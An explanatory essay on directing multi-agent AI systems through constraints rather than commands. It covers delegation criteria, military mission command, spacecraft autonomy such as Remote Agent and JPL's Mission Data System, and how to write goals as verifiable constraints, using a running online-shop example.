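# Goals as constraints rather than commands in multi-agent AI systems

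## What constraints and commands are

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work at the same time on connected tasks. Its owners can either have one central part decide what each program does next and send out orders, or set limits and required results and let each program choose how to meet them. Engineers faced this choice with spacecraft, robots and data centres before language models existed, and organisation theorists have long studied a similar choice in firms.

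An *agent* here means a program, usually built on a language model, that observes, decides and acts on its own for a time. The standard textbook definition, which the chapter *Autonomous Systems Architectures* takes from Russell and Norvig, is looser: an agent perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so even a thermostat qualifies. The choice between orders and limits depends on whether the program can find a course of action that nobody wrote down for it, because a program that can only run fixed steps can't use the freedom that a limit leaves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the same distinction between a process, which executes a program, and an agent, which pursues a goal by making and revising plans under limits of information, resources, authority and time.

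A *command* is an instruction to carry out a particular action, such as "start nine servers". A *constraint* is a condition that behaviour or its results must satisfy, such as "answer searches within one second". It leaves open which actions satisfy it.

### One shop under orders and under limits

An online shop might have ten services: search, product pages, recommendations, basket, checkout, payments, stock, delivery, customer messages and fraud checks. One agent runs each service. The agents rent servers for $10 per server per hour, and together they may spend at most $1,000 an hour, enough for 100 servers. On an ordinary afternoon, every service runs nine servers, so the bill is $900 an hour. At 6 p.m., a sale begins and the number of searches doubles.

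Suppose first that the shop has a *coordinator*, an agent, program or person that assigns the work. The coordinator reads the figures from all ten services, works out that search now needs eighteen servers, and orders the search agent to start nine more. The bill rises to $990. Twenty minutes later the shoppers reach the checkout, which needs five more servers, but the budget allows only one more. The coordinator orders the recommendations agent to shut down four and the checkout agent to start five. In this arrangement, called *central command*, one coordinator decides what each agent does next.

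The owner could instead remove the coordinator and give each agent conditions to meet. The search agent must answer 99 of every 100 searches within one second and stay within its share of the joint limit, here a tenth, or $100 an hour. When searches double, it can afford only one more server, so it stores the answers to the most common searches, shows twenty results per page instead of fifty, and puts off rebuilding its index until midnight. The owner didn't foresee these measures and didn't need to. But if they fall short, searches slow down while the recommendations agent holds money it could have spared. A coordinator with information about all the agents would have moved that money at once.

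If the coordinator crashes at five past six, the agents carry out their last orders and wait, nobody adds servers, and the services overload one after another. The coordinator is a *single point of failure*, a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. It is also a *single point of control*, a part from which the owner, or a thief with the owner's password, can direct the whole system. Larger command systems are structured in the same way. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes hierarchical control as a tree in which every controller has exactly one controller above it, with data passing up and commands passing down. Because there is only one route upwards, a controller that fails cuts off everything beneath it, which is the whole system if the root fails.

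The part whose failure would stop a system is often also the part used to control it, but they can be different parts. If all ten services depend on one database, the shop stops when the database breaks down, but nobody can direct the agents through it. The owner can direct all ten agents by posting the spending limit on a web page, and if the page goes offline, they can keep working under the last limit they read.

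### Constraints as sets of permitted behaviour

Mackworth and Zhang (2003) define constraints mathematically in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*. Let D be a domain of interest, such as velocities, distances, sentences or even commands. A constraint C is a subset of D, and an element d satisfies C exactly when d belongs to C. The definition does not specify how an agent should satisfy the constraint.

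For the shop, let D be all the ways of giving whole numbers of servers to the ten services. If the constraint is that every service runs at least one server and all ten together run no more than 100, then "100 choose 10" allocations satisfy it, or about 17.3 trillion. A tighter constraint, that every service runs between one and ten servers, allows 10 to the power of 10, or ten billion. Every allocation in both sets stays within the $1,000 limit, but only the larger set contains the coordinator's choice of eighteen servers for search.

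An even tighter rule, requiring exactly ten servers for every service, leaves only one possible allocation. It is worded as a constraint, but for server numbers it is a command. At the other extreme, a rule that the shop may not run more than 5,000 servers gives the agents no direction if the budget already rules that out. The difference between commands and constraints is therefore one of degree. Even "start nine servers" usually lets the agent choose the data centre and the type of machine.

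Constraints can also combine into a command without anyone intending it. An agent under two constraints can choose only from the options that satisfy both. If the finance department caps search's spending at $100 an hour, which pays for up to ten servers, and the sales department requires at least ten for the evening rush, search must run exactly ten, even though each department set only a reasonable limit. How much choice an agent has therefore depends on all its constraints together.

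Counting the options is only a rough guide to freedom, though, because the count includes bad ones. One of the 17.3 trillion allocations puts 91 servers on customer messages and one on each of the other services. The freedom is useful only if the set contains good behaviour and the agent can find it.

Some constraints are not set by anyone. In *The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis*, a paper about government planning, Majone (1974) distinguishes logical, empirical and policy constraints. If an owner gives an agent a $1,000 spending limit, the agent cannot buy ten shares at $110 each, which is a logical constraint. The number of searches a server can handle per second is an empirical constraint, and the figure may change with better knowledge. The $1,000 limit is a policy constraint because the owner chose it and can change it. Majone argues that calculating the gain from relaxing a constraint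 really makes sense only for policy constraints. It helps an agent to know which kind of limit it has hit, since asking the owner for relief works only if the owner set the limit.

### Simon's argument about goals

Herbert Simon, an economist and organisation theorist, argued in "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964) that an organisation's goal is the whole set of constraints its actions must satisfy. He reasoned that a real decision has to meet many requirements at once, and that the person deciding looks for a course of action that meets them all. He therefore disputed the common practice of calling one requirement, such as a shop's need to make a profit, the goal and treating the rest as side conditions.

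A problem Simon used in a different paper, finding the cheapest diet that supplies certain nutrients, helps show why. Cost looks like the goal and the nutrients look like constraints, but the roles reverse if one fixes the budget and asks for the most nourishing diet it will buy. The shop's owner can likewise ask for the lowest spending that keeps searches under one second, for the fastest searches that $1,000 an hour will buy, or for any plan that stays within both limits. In the last version, only the two limits together could be called the goal.

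Simon accepted that people have reasons to single out one requirement. It may be the one that motivates them, or the one they use to think up plans, which they then test against the rest. These reasons concern the person deciding and how the search proceeds, and they do not make the other requirements any less binding.

Simon's better-known idea of *satisficing*, or accepting an option that is good enough, fits this picture. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, point out that Simon had several distinct constraints in mind, though many readers take him to mean a threshold on a single score. A surplus on one constraint does not make up for a shortfall on another, so a shop's low running costs do not make up for a slow checkout. A constraint can also guide choices before it is met. In the model in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026),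 an agent's satisfaction level defines a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single best option, but it still ranks the options when all of them fall short. If the search agent must answer within one second and can so far manage only 1.4 or 1.9, the limit still gives it a reason to prefer 1.4.

Software designers often use "goal" in much the same sense. *Describing objectives*, a set of notes on how programs select actions, describes a goal as a partial state that the system should try to achieve, which leaves the rest of the world unspecified. Some spacecraft engineers explicitly define a goal as a constraint on a state over a period of time.

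So calling one requirement "the goal" is a choice that affects what agents do. Suppose that 80 servers are the fewest that keep every service fast enough. Agents with low cost as their goal will cut to 80 servers and stay there, and the next burst of customers will make some services too slow. Agents that treat both cost and speed as limits may settle anywhere between 80 and 100.

Mohr (1973), in *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, found the attempts by Simon and others to do without a goal concept unconvincing in important respects, especially for evaluating organisations, but agreed that goals are multiple and that researchers have to find them by observation. Judged only by its two constraints, the shop would do well if it closed for the night, because it would spend nothing and have no searches to answer late, yet it would be useless. Adding the constraint that customers can buy things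 fixes this, but somebody has to know what the shop is for to notice that the constraint is missing. Simon's view seems right about how to direct action, but it gives less help with judging whether the list of constraints is complete.

*Organizational Goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018) reviews a tradition, going back to Cyert and March in 1963, that treats a firm as a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others who bargain over its goals. The shop's constraints are likely to be such a settlement between finance, sales and security, so one shouldn't expect them to follow from a single purpose.

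A long list also has drawbacks. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated organisations whose members pursued many weakly correlated goals. The members could not find changes that improved performance across all the goals, so they stuck with what they had. They did better with only some of the goals, for instance when each department had different ones. Limits should be less paralysing than such goals, because an agent may let a measure get worse as long as it stays within bounds. The simulated actors were also not language models, but *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues by analogy that the comparison with people holds, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, much as a manager has limited attention. The analogy is plausible, and it supports giving the search agent only the few conditions that bear on search and keeping the shop's full list elsewhere.

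### Who decides, and in what form

Discussions of multi-agent systems often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a centre or the agents themselves decide. The second is whether the direction takes the form of actions to carry out or conditions to satisfy. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second, and the shop can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Direction as actions | Direction as conditions |
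| --- | --- | --- |
| **A centre decides** | The coordinator orders the search agent to start nine servers. | The owner's office posts the $1,000 limit and the required response times, and never mentions a particular server. |
| **The agents decide** | The ten agents vote to pause all software updates at six o'clock, and each then pauses its own. | The search and recommendations agents agree that recommendations will run at most six servers until midnight, so that search may run up to fourteen. |

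Only the top left box is central command. An owner can avoid it and still keep central authority, because a centre can set conditions without dictating actions. Agents without a centre can still bind one another to particular actions, as they do in the vote.

A centre that issues only constraints is a single point of failure only if the agents need an answer from it before they act. A limit it has already set still applies when the centre goes offline. *Autonomous Systems Architectures* describes a governor, an added agent that approves or rejects each plan the rest of the system proposes. Ronald Arkin proposed one for military drones, to block plans it classified as unethical. A governor proposes no plans of its own, so it only constrains. But if every plan needs its approval, its breakdown halts the system, just as a coordinator's would.

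A centre can also give up commands and still keep its power by setting constraints. Majone imagines one player who chooses the objective and another who chooses the constraints, and says that the player with the constraints can make the other's power "largely illusory". The shop's owner could let the recommendations agent do whatever it judges best for customers but cap its spending at $10 an hour. The agent would then make every decision itself but have only one server to work with. Majone's point also applies in reverse, since other parties can have a real part in a single decision-maker's choices if it has to accept constraints from them. A coordinator might assign every server in the shop, but if it must respect a minimum of six that the payments agent has set for itself, it shares its power with that agent.

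## Deciding which decisions to leave to the agents

An owner can hand over only some decisions to the agents. For example, the shop's owner can let the search agent choose how to speed up searches but require a person's approval before any agent deletes customer records.

### Reasons to hand a decision over

Sometimes the centre can't answer in time. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22.4 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, and according to NASA the rovers there have no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. When the planets are farthest apart, an operator who saw a rock in a rover's path would be looking at a 22-minute-old picture, and the order to stop would take another 22 minutes to arrive.

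This delay makes it impossible to steer a rover by joystick, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains. For 28 years, human drivers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rovers, have sent routes marked by waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models, working on Earth, chose the waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them. AI took over a planning job from people, but the division of decisions between Earth and the rover stayed much the same.

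A spacecraft farther from Earth has to make more decisions itself. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues describe an imagined mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where a signal from Earth takes about four hours to reach the spacecraft. If the spacecraft spots a plume while mapping Triton, it changes its own plan to observe it, because the flyby might be over before Earth could reply. Scientists give the spacecraft a ranked list of goals, possibly more than it can achieve, and it skips the low-ranked ones when time runs short. Afterwards, people on the ground have to reconstruct what it decided and why.

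Messages in the online shop travel almost instantly, so most of the delay comes from the time the coordinator takes to decide and the queue of requests. Suppose each of the ten agents asks for six decisions a minute, and the coordinator takes four seconds over each. The coordinator then receives 60 requests a minute but can answer only 15, so the queue grows by 45 every minute. After ten minutes, 450 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour.

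If the agents settle 95% of these decisions themselves and refer only 5% upward, the coordinator receives three requests a minute. At 4 seconds each, these keep it busy a fifth of the time. For requests that arrive at random and take exactly *s* seconds each, a standard formula gives the average wait as ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the fraction of time the coordinator is busy. The average wait is half a second when agents refer 5% of decisions, 8 seconds at 20% and 48 seconds at 24%. At 25%, the queue grows without limit. Since requests bunch together when a sale begins, the owner should keep the share well below that point.

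The owner could also run five coordinators in parallel, but they would share the same $1,000 an hour and have to consult one another. A single coordinator could use a faster model, or answer many requests at once by reallocating servers every minute. Overload is therefore a good reason to send the coordinator fewer questions, but it doesn't help much in choosing which ones.

Which decisions to leave to the agents depends partly on who knows what. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, Hayek (1945) drew attention to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of a shipper who earns a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A central planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded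 that such decisions must go to the "man on the spot". In the shop, a coordinator might see that searches take 0.4 seconds on average and leave search alone, while the search agent can see that searches for winter boots, the main item in the sale, take three seconds.

The argument is weaker for software than for a national economy, because the search agent could forward its entire log. But the coordinator would then have to read ten logs, and if it asked for summaries instead, it would lose the detail about boots. When it has little else to do, the coordinator might have time to read everything and decide better than any single agent.

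Hayek also accepted that local knowledge isn't enough, because people need to fit their decisions into the wider economy. He thought prices supply most of the information they need to do this. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't have to know why, only that it costs more. The shop's agents lack this signal, since a server costs $10 an hour no matter how badly another service needs it.

### Reasons to keep a decision at the centre

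Central command works well for steps that need close coordination. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, gives air assaults and certain river crossings as examples of operations that may need more centralised control, because several units must act together in a short time. A pursuit needs less coordination and leaves more room for initiative. The shop has a similar problem when it changes the format of the product records that all ten services read. If the stock agent switches at 2:00 and the checkout agent at 2:05, orders may fail for five minutes. A coordinator can avoid this by ordering every agent to switch at the same time.

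Irreversibility is another reason to keep a decision from the agents. An unnecessary server wastes $10 an hour until someone turns it off, but customer records can't be recovered once an agent has erased every copy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists *reversibility* among the features of a task that are relevant to delegation, along with *verifiability*, or how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so it matters little whether the agent that wrote it is trustworthy. Open-ended research is harder to check, so it requires either a trusted agent or expensive oversight.

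Hayek's argument can also support making a decision centrally when the coordinator has the relevant knowledge, as it did when it moved servers from recommendations to checkout.

Finally, central command makes it easier to say who is accountable. Suppose the search agent stops showing safety notices to save time, while the product-page agent leaves them out because it assumes that search shows them. Customers then miss a product recall that nobody decided to hide. If one coordinator had ordered both changes, the owner could at least trace the decision. But an owner can delegate and still be accountable. Under the Army's doctrine, commanders who delegate authority remain responsible for how their subordinates use it. To delegate this way, the owner needs a record of who may decide what. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, requires a register of each delegated task,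 with the level of autonomy, the reason for it and the agent's past performance.

### How armies delegate

Under the Army's approach, called *mission command*, a commander specifies the result and its purpose, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The idea goes back to Prussian reforms after a defeat by Napoleon. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The manual makes the same point and adds that no single person can keep up with all the decisions that combat requires.

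A mission order contains the mission, the organisation of the force, the overall plan, each unit's tasks and as few coordination instructions as possible. It also contains the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at the end. It leaves out how to do each task and anything that standing procedures already cover. In April 1864, General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see his plan.

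The intent matters most when the plan stops working. Subordinates should follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when they can. Before departing from the plan, they weigh the benefit against the risk of losing coordination with the wider operation and, if there is time, try to consult the commander. In July 1943, high winds scattered American paratroopers over Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby instead of spending hours regrouping, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

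A statement of intent can also make up for a missing constraint. An agent told what the shop is for would not close it for the night to save money.

Mission command depends on competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation, and AI agents meet these conditions unevenly. Competence is the easiest to establish, because an owner can test the search agent on a hundred simulated sales before a real one. But the results are weak evidence of how the agent will handle other kinds of decision, so the owner needs a separate record for each kind.

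Trust is harder to establish with agents. The Army builds it through shared experience over time, but if the owner replaces the model behind an agent overnight, the agent's old record may no longer apply. Agents that run on the same model have one advantage over soldiers, in that the record of one is evidence about the others, but they are also likely to share the model's weaknesses. Shared understanding takes work too, because agents with identical training may still be reading different figures. The owner has to give them the intent and keep them informed of the situation.

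The riskiest part to copy is the duty to depart from orders. An agent that misunderstands the owner's intent could do much more harm with this freedom than by following an outdated plan. It seems sensible to let agents depart from plans but not from certain limits. For instance, the search agent may abandon tonight's index rebuild, but it may not decide that the sale justifies spending $1,200 an hour.

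### Several levels of direction on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues recount in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that the program's designers first tried to automate as much as possible, but changed the design once they began working with its future operators. The operators wanted to choose how much to leave to the program, even from one activity to the next.

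The full design therefore offered four levels of direction. Operators could send goals, such as photographing asteroids during a certain period, and let the program make the plan. They could fix some parts of the plan and leave the rest open. They could send a complete plan and let the program choose how to carry out each step, or send a file of low-level commands with a time for each. They set the level of autonomy mostly by how much detail they sent.

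Operators wanted the lower levels of autonomy for practical reasons. They could start with very little and add more as they gained confidence. For a risky manoeuvre, they might accept the higher cost of controlling everything from the ground. They might also need to do something the program would normally prevent, such as turning fast to shake loose a stuck solar panel.

If operators mix the levels, a command from the ground may interfere with work in progress, because they no longer know exactly what the spacecraft is doing when the program makes its own choices. They can first force the spacecraft into a standby state, but this interrupts everything else. They can make a command conditional on a particular situation, but that situation may never arise. They can also send information as advice, which is safer but gives them less control. The shop's owner would have the same problem if they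 ordered a server to restart just as the search agent was moving its traffic there.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the flight test began on 17 May. The next morning, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine. The operators investigated with low-level commands and then stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives met. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other. This is a *deadlock*, in which agents, or here parts of one agent, wait for one another and none can proceed.

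The fault depended on very unlikely timing and had not appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of system testing. Yet *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found an error of the same form in another part of the code two years earlier. They used a model checker, a tool that examines every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. In that error, a thread checks for new events, finds none, then sleeps until a signal arrives. If the signal comes between the check and the sleep, the thread misses it and keeps waiting.

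Three days after stopping the experiment, the team ran a new six-hour test that met the remaining objectives. The team had written a repair for the fault, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was unlikely to recur.

The plan was sound, but the part of Remote Agent that carried out plans had a fault. An agent can therefore make good decisions and still freeze while acting on them. The operators coped because they had kept a way to send low-level commands, and they could have disabled Remote Agent completely with a single command. An owner who hands over a decision should likewise keep a way to inspect the agent and overrule it.

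### Who decided what in the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger group of agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

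OpenAI's staff chose the problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a disproof. They also set easier problems, including a related one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. When nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try varied approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the groups' most useful insights and pass them on.

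The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. A coordinator reading each message for four seconds would have needed 125 days.

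The staff made the decisions that required an overview of all the groups, such as where to move agents after the Euler result, and left the choice of each mathematical step to the agents. The task suited delegation unusually well because a failed attempt wasted only computing time and Lean could check a successful one. OpenAI does not describe how agents within a group divided their work, so some of them may have acted as coordinators. It also does not report a run without the staff's guidance. Measuring how much that guidance helped would require a controlled comparison of differently organised teams.

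### A procedure for sorting decisions

The shop's owner can sort decisions by asking five questions about each kind:

1. **Can someone undo it at a bearable cost?** If not, the agent should prepare the decision and a person should approve it.
2. **Does it affect other agents' work?** If it requires them to act in step, or uses something they share, the centre should decide or set a limit within which the agent is free.
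3. **Must it happen before the centre could answer?** If so, the agent has to act alone, and the owner should settle in advance what it may do. The time to allow for includes any queue, and the centre may also be offline.
4. **Can someone check the result cheaply?** If so, checking afterwards may be enough. If not, the decision needs more review beforehand.
5. **Has this agent made this kind of decision well before?** If not, a person should review its choices until it has a record.

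The table applies the questions to six decisions, with answers that assume an ordinary shop.

| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Affects others' work? | Too urgent to ask? | Easy to check? | Agent competent? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store the answers to common searches | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | The search agent |
| Reply to complaints about late deliveries | Partly, with a correction | Hardly | No | Yes, by reading a sample | Unknown, new model | The messages agent, with a person reviewing each reply at first |
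| Move four servers from recommendations to checkout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but sees only its own service | The centre |
| Change the format of product records | With difficulty | Yes, all ten services | No | Yes, in a trial run | Yes, for its own part | The centre, which orders a timed switch |
| Erase old customer records | No | Sometimes | No | No, once they are gone | Yes | A person, from a list the agent prepares |
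| Stop all payments after signs of a break-in | Yes, by restarting them | Yes | Yes | Only after an investigation | Yes, in drills | The payments agent, under a rule set in advance |

For stopping payments, the answers to the questions conflict. The decision affects the whole shop, which is a reason to ask the centre, but waiting could let a thief copy thousands of card numbers. A false alarm would lose the shop some sales, while nobody can take back stolen card numbers. The owner can therefore let the payments agent stop payments at once and allow only a person to restart them.

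The entries should change with experience. A person might read the first 200 replies to complaints and then, if few contain mistakes, only one in twenty. If mistakes increase, the person should go back to reading them all. *HAIF* makes such reversals routine because organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep delegating more.

An owner can also change a decision to make it safer to hand over. If the shop keeps deleted customer records in a locked archive for 30 days before erasing them, an agent can delete records without asking, and a person can check the archive once a week and restore anything the agent should have kept.

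## Writing a goal as a constraint

An owner who leaves a decision to an agent still has to write down what the agent must achieve. Spacecraft engineers have one precise way to do this. JPL started the Mission Data System (MDS) project in 1998, partly because the engineers who specified a system and those who programmed it often misunderstood each other, which led to defects, according to JPL's *MDS Overview*. Under MDS, operators direct a spacecraft with goals instead of commands. JPL's *MDS Architecture* defines a goal as "a constraint on the history of state knowledge over some interval of time".

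### How goals work in the Mission Data System

A *state variable* records how one feature of the system changes over time, such as the temperature of a transmitter. An *estimator* works out the variable's value from measurements and other evidence. A *controller* compares that value with the goal and issues commands to keep it within the permitted range. *An Ontology for State Analysis* (Wagner, Rouquette and colleagues, 2012) explains that separating the estimator from the controller makes the assessment of the system more objective. The shop's owner has the same reason not to let the checkout agent time its own replies.

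The definition refers to "state knowledge" because a spacecraft can compare a goal only with its own estimates. If a thermometer sticks at 15 °C, the temperature goal will seem to be met while the transmitter freezes. MDS therefore also has goals for the quality of the estimates, such as knowing the temperature to within one degree. NASA's *DART* spacecraft crashed into the craft it was supposed to approach. *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control*, a 2009 Caltech thesis, attributes the crash to a gap between *DART*'s actual and estimated positions, which kept its collision-avoidance software from working.

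Barrett, Knight and colleagues give a small example in *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System*. An operator wants a spacecraft to send data for ten minutes, starting 6,000 seconds after a reference time. The transmitter works only when it is warm, so the software itself adds further goals. The temperature must stay between 10 and 20 °C during the transmission. Before that, the spacecraft has between 100 and 900 seconds to bring it into this range, and the heater must be on throughout. These goals, and the points in time that connect them, form a *goal network*.

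If several goals apply to the same state variable, the software tries to merge them. For example, the goal of 10 to 20 °C is compatible with a general rule to stay between 0 and 50 °C. If the rule is instead to stay between 0 and 5 °C, the ranges don't overlap, so the software has to look for another plan.

Suppose the heater switches itself off at 5,400 seconds. The software detects this by comparing each new estimate with the goals in force. There is still time to warm the transmitter, so the software reschedules the warming and tries the heater again. If the heater fails at 5,910 seconds, only 90 seconds remain, and warming takes at least 100. The software must then cancel the transmission or put the spacecraft into a safe state, unless the engineers have given it another method, such as a slower transmission that doesn't need a warm transmitter.

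Given the command "turn the heater on at 5,100 seconds", the spacecraft could check that it had carried it out. But the command doesn't specify the temperature or how long the heater must stay on, so the spacecraft couldn't tell from it that a failure at 5,400 seconds mattered. Reinholtz and Wagner (2013), in *Mission Data System Java Edition Version 7*, note that a command only implies an intention that lasts until the next command, while a goal states the interval explicitly. Daniel Dvorak, a JPL engineer, wrote in a 2008 abstract included in JPL's *Publications* that when operators send sequences of commands, the objectives and health limits behind them stay on the ground.

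Software can also use a goal to predict problems. NASA Tech Briefs (2012) describes a version of MDS for a lunar rover that astronauts drive between scientific stops. As they use up the battery, the software keeps recalculating whether the charge will last for the rest of the plan. If it won't, they can shorten the trip while they still have several options for doing it.

### How far engineers used it

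JPL used MDS much less than it had planned. In 2004, it intended the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the rover Curiosity, to be the first science mission to rely on MDS and advanced autonomous software. Engineers had already tried MDS on Rocky 7, a research rover. In the simplest test, the rover waited five seconds, turned 90 degrees, drove three metres and parked. This test involved constraints on 54 state variables.

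Curiosity landed in August 2012. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes how its operators translated each day's plan into sequences of commands. NASA's pre-launch page *Technologies of Broad Benefit* also describes daily sequences of instructions. Neither gives a reason for the change, but other JPL engineers had identified obstacles. In *Goal-based Operations*, Ingham (2006) summed up one attitude among project managers as "If it hasn't flown before, I don't want to fly it".

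Testing was another obstacle. A command sequence runs in one order, while a goal network can branch whenever something fails. According to the thesis chapter *Automatic Conversion Method for the Safety Verification of Goal-Based Control Systems*, goal networks could not be used in real applications because all these branches were difficult to check, and the risk of unverified software outweighed the benefit.

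Other projects have used parts of the approach. In 2008, JPL engineers demonstrated goal-based control on a prototype array of antennas. The designers of the European Extremely Large Telescope, which has over a thousand movable mirror segments, used State Analysis, the design method that accompanies MDS. JPL also offers the MDS software for licensing. Still, the shop's owner can be more confident in using the definition of a goal than in expecting a large system to run well on goals alone.

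### The parts of a usable constraint

*Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations*, the 2006 outline for a GSAW working group led by Dvorak, advised operators to specify in a verifiable form what they want to happen, not how to make it happen. The shop's owner might apply this advice to the command "start two more checkout servers at 18:00".

The command brings the checkout from nine servers to eleven. On a quiet evening, the extra two waste $20 an hour. On the evening of the sale, the checkout needs fourteen, so eleven are too few. What the owner really wants is a fast checkout, so they could write:

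> 95% of checkout requests answered within 200 ms in every five-minute window from 18:00 to 23:00, using 3 to 25 servers.

A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second, so 200 ms is a fifth of a second. If 6,000 requests arrive in five minutes, up to 300 of them may take longer. The agent can add servers, simplify the payment page or postpone other work. At 25 servers, the checkout would cost $250 an hour, so the owner has to let it use more than a tenth of the joint budget.

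The sentence still leaves out some of what the agent and the owner need to know. A usable constraint has seven parts:

| Part | For the checkout | Why it is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Share of requests answered within 200 ms, and number of servers | "Keep the checkout fast" gives nobody a figure to check |
| Permitted range | At least 95%, and 3 to 25 servers | The agent must be able to tell a small dip from a breach |
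| Period | Every five-minute window from 18:00 to 23:00 | An average over the whole evening could hide a terrible half hour |
| Means of measurement | A timer at the shop's entry point, outside the agent's control | An agent that times itself could leave out the slow part |
| Priority | Below the joint spending limit, above optional features | The agent may be unable to meet everything |
| Responsible agent | The checkout agent | Two agents might each expect the other to act |
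| Expiry | Sunday at 23:00, when the sale ends, unless the owner renews it | Old rules pile up and restrict agents for no reason |

The period and the expiry are different. The constraint applies for five hours each evening, but the whole rule lapses on Sunday.

MDS covers most of these parts. The thesis chapter lists a start, an end, a state variable and a constraint for every goal. Each state variable has one estimator and one controller, so it is clear which component measures it and which acts on it. The software schedules requests in order of priority.

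Goals in the thesis also have entry conditions, which must hold before a goal begins. These would be useful in the shop too, because if the checkout is already slow at 17:59, the agent will probably breach the constraint in the first window whatever it does. The owner can avoid this by telling the agent about the constraint at 17:30, so it has time to prepare, much as the spacecraft warms its transmitter in advance.

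### Why prohibitions are not enough

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Robust Adaptive Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Talcott, 2016) describes robots that patrol a grid with a charging station in the centre. A robot must not run out of energy, and two robots must not occupy the same square. A robot could obey both rules by staying at the charging station forever. A third rule therefore requires each robot to keep patrolling when it isn't charging.

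The first two rules are *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens. The third is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined liveness in "Defining Liveness" (1985). A system violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property can always still be satisfied, whatever has happened so far. Alpern and Schneider proved that any property of a system's individual histories is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

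Engineers often write such properties in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", or at every point from now on, and ◇ means "eventually", or at some point from now on. The shop could have one property of each kind:

- **Safety:** □(checkout servers ≤ 25). The checkout never runs more than 25 servers.
- **Liveness:** □(order submitted → ◇ order answered). Whenever a customer submits an order, the shop eventually answers it.

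An owner who worries about accidents may write only prohibitions, such as never running more than 25 servers, never deleting a customer's record, and never revealing a card number. An agent can obey all of these by doing nothing.

The liveness property above forbids the shop from ignoring orders, but it is too weak, because an answer a year later would satisfy it. A monitoring program could also never report a breach, since the answer might still come. A deadline solves both problems. If the shop must answer within 200 ms, the monitor can report a breach as soon as 200 ms pass without an answer.

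Adding the deadline technically turns the requirement into a safety property, where the bad event is a customer waiting too long. But an idle agent, which would satisfy the prohibitions, would violate this requirement once a customer submitted an order. Owners therefore don't need to worry much about classifying each rule. They can go through the whole list and check whether an agent that did nothing would pass.

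### When a constraint may give way

An agent may never break a *hard constraint*. It may break a *soft constraint* for a stated penalty, or when a higher priority requires it. Talcott warns that rigid constraints are likely to fail in an unpredictable environment, where wind might push a robot off course. The checkout constraint leaves room for some bad luck by allowing 5% of replies to be late.

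Hard constraints suit limits that the owner would not let an agent break for any benefit, such as a ban on revealing card numbers. An agent should have few of them, because two that conflict can leave it with no permitted action.

The owner can use *weights* or *strict priority* for soft constraints. With weights, each constraint has a number for its importance, and the agent chooses the plan whose satisfied constraints have the largest total weight. With strict priority, the agent satisfies the most important constraint first and uses the next one only to choose among the plans that remain.

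These methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the checkout agent already runs 25 servers and still can't keep up. It has three soft constraints: answer within 200 ms, show delivery dates on the payment page, and recheck discount codes whenever the basket changes. It can restore speed only by switching off both features. The owner has given speed a weight of 5 and each feature a weight of 3.

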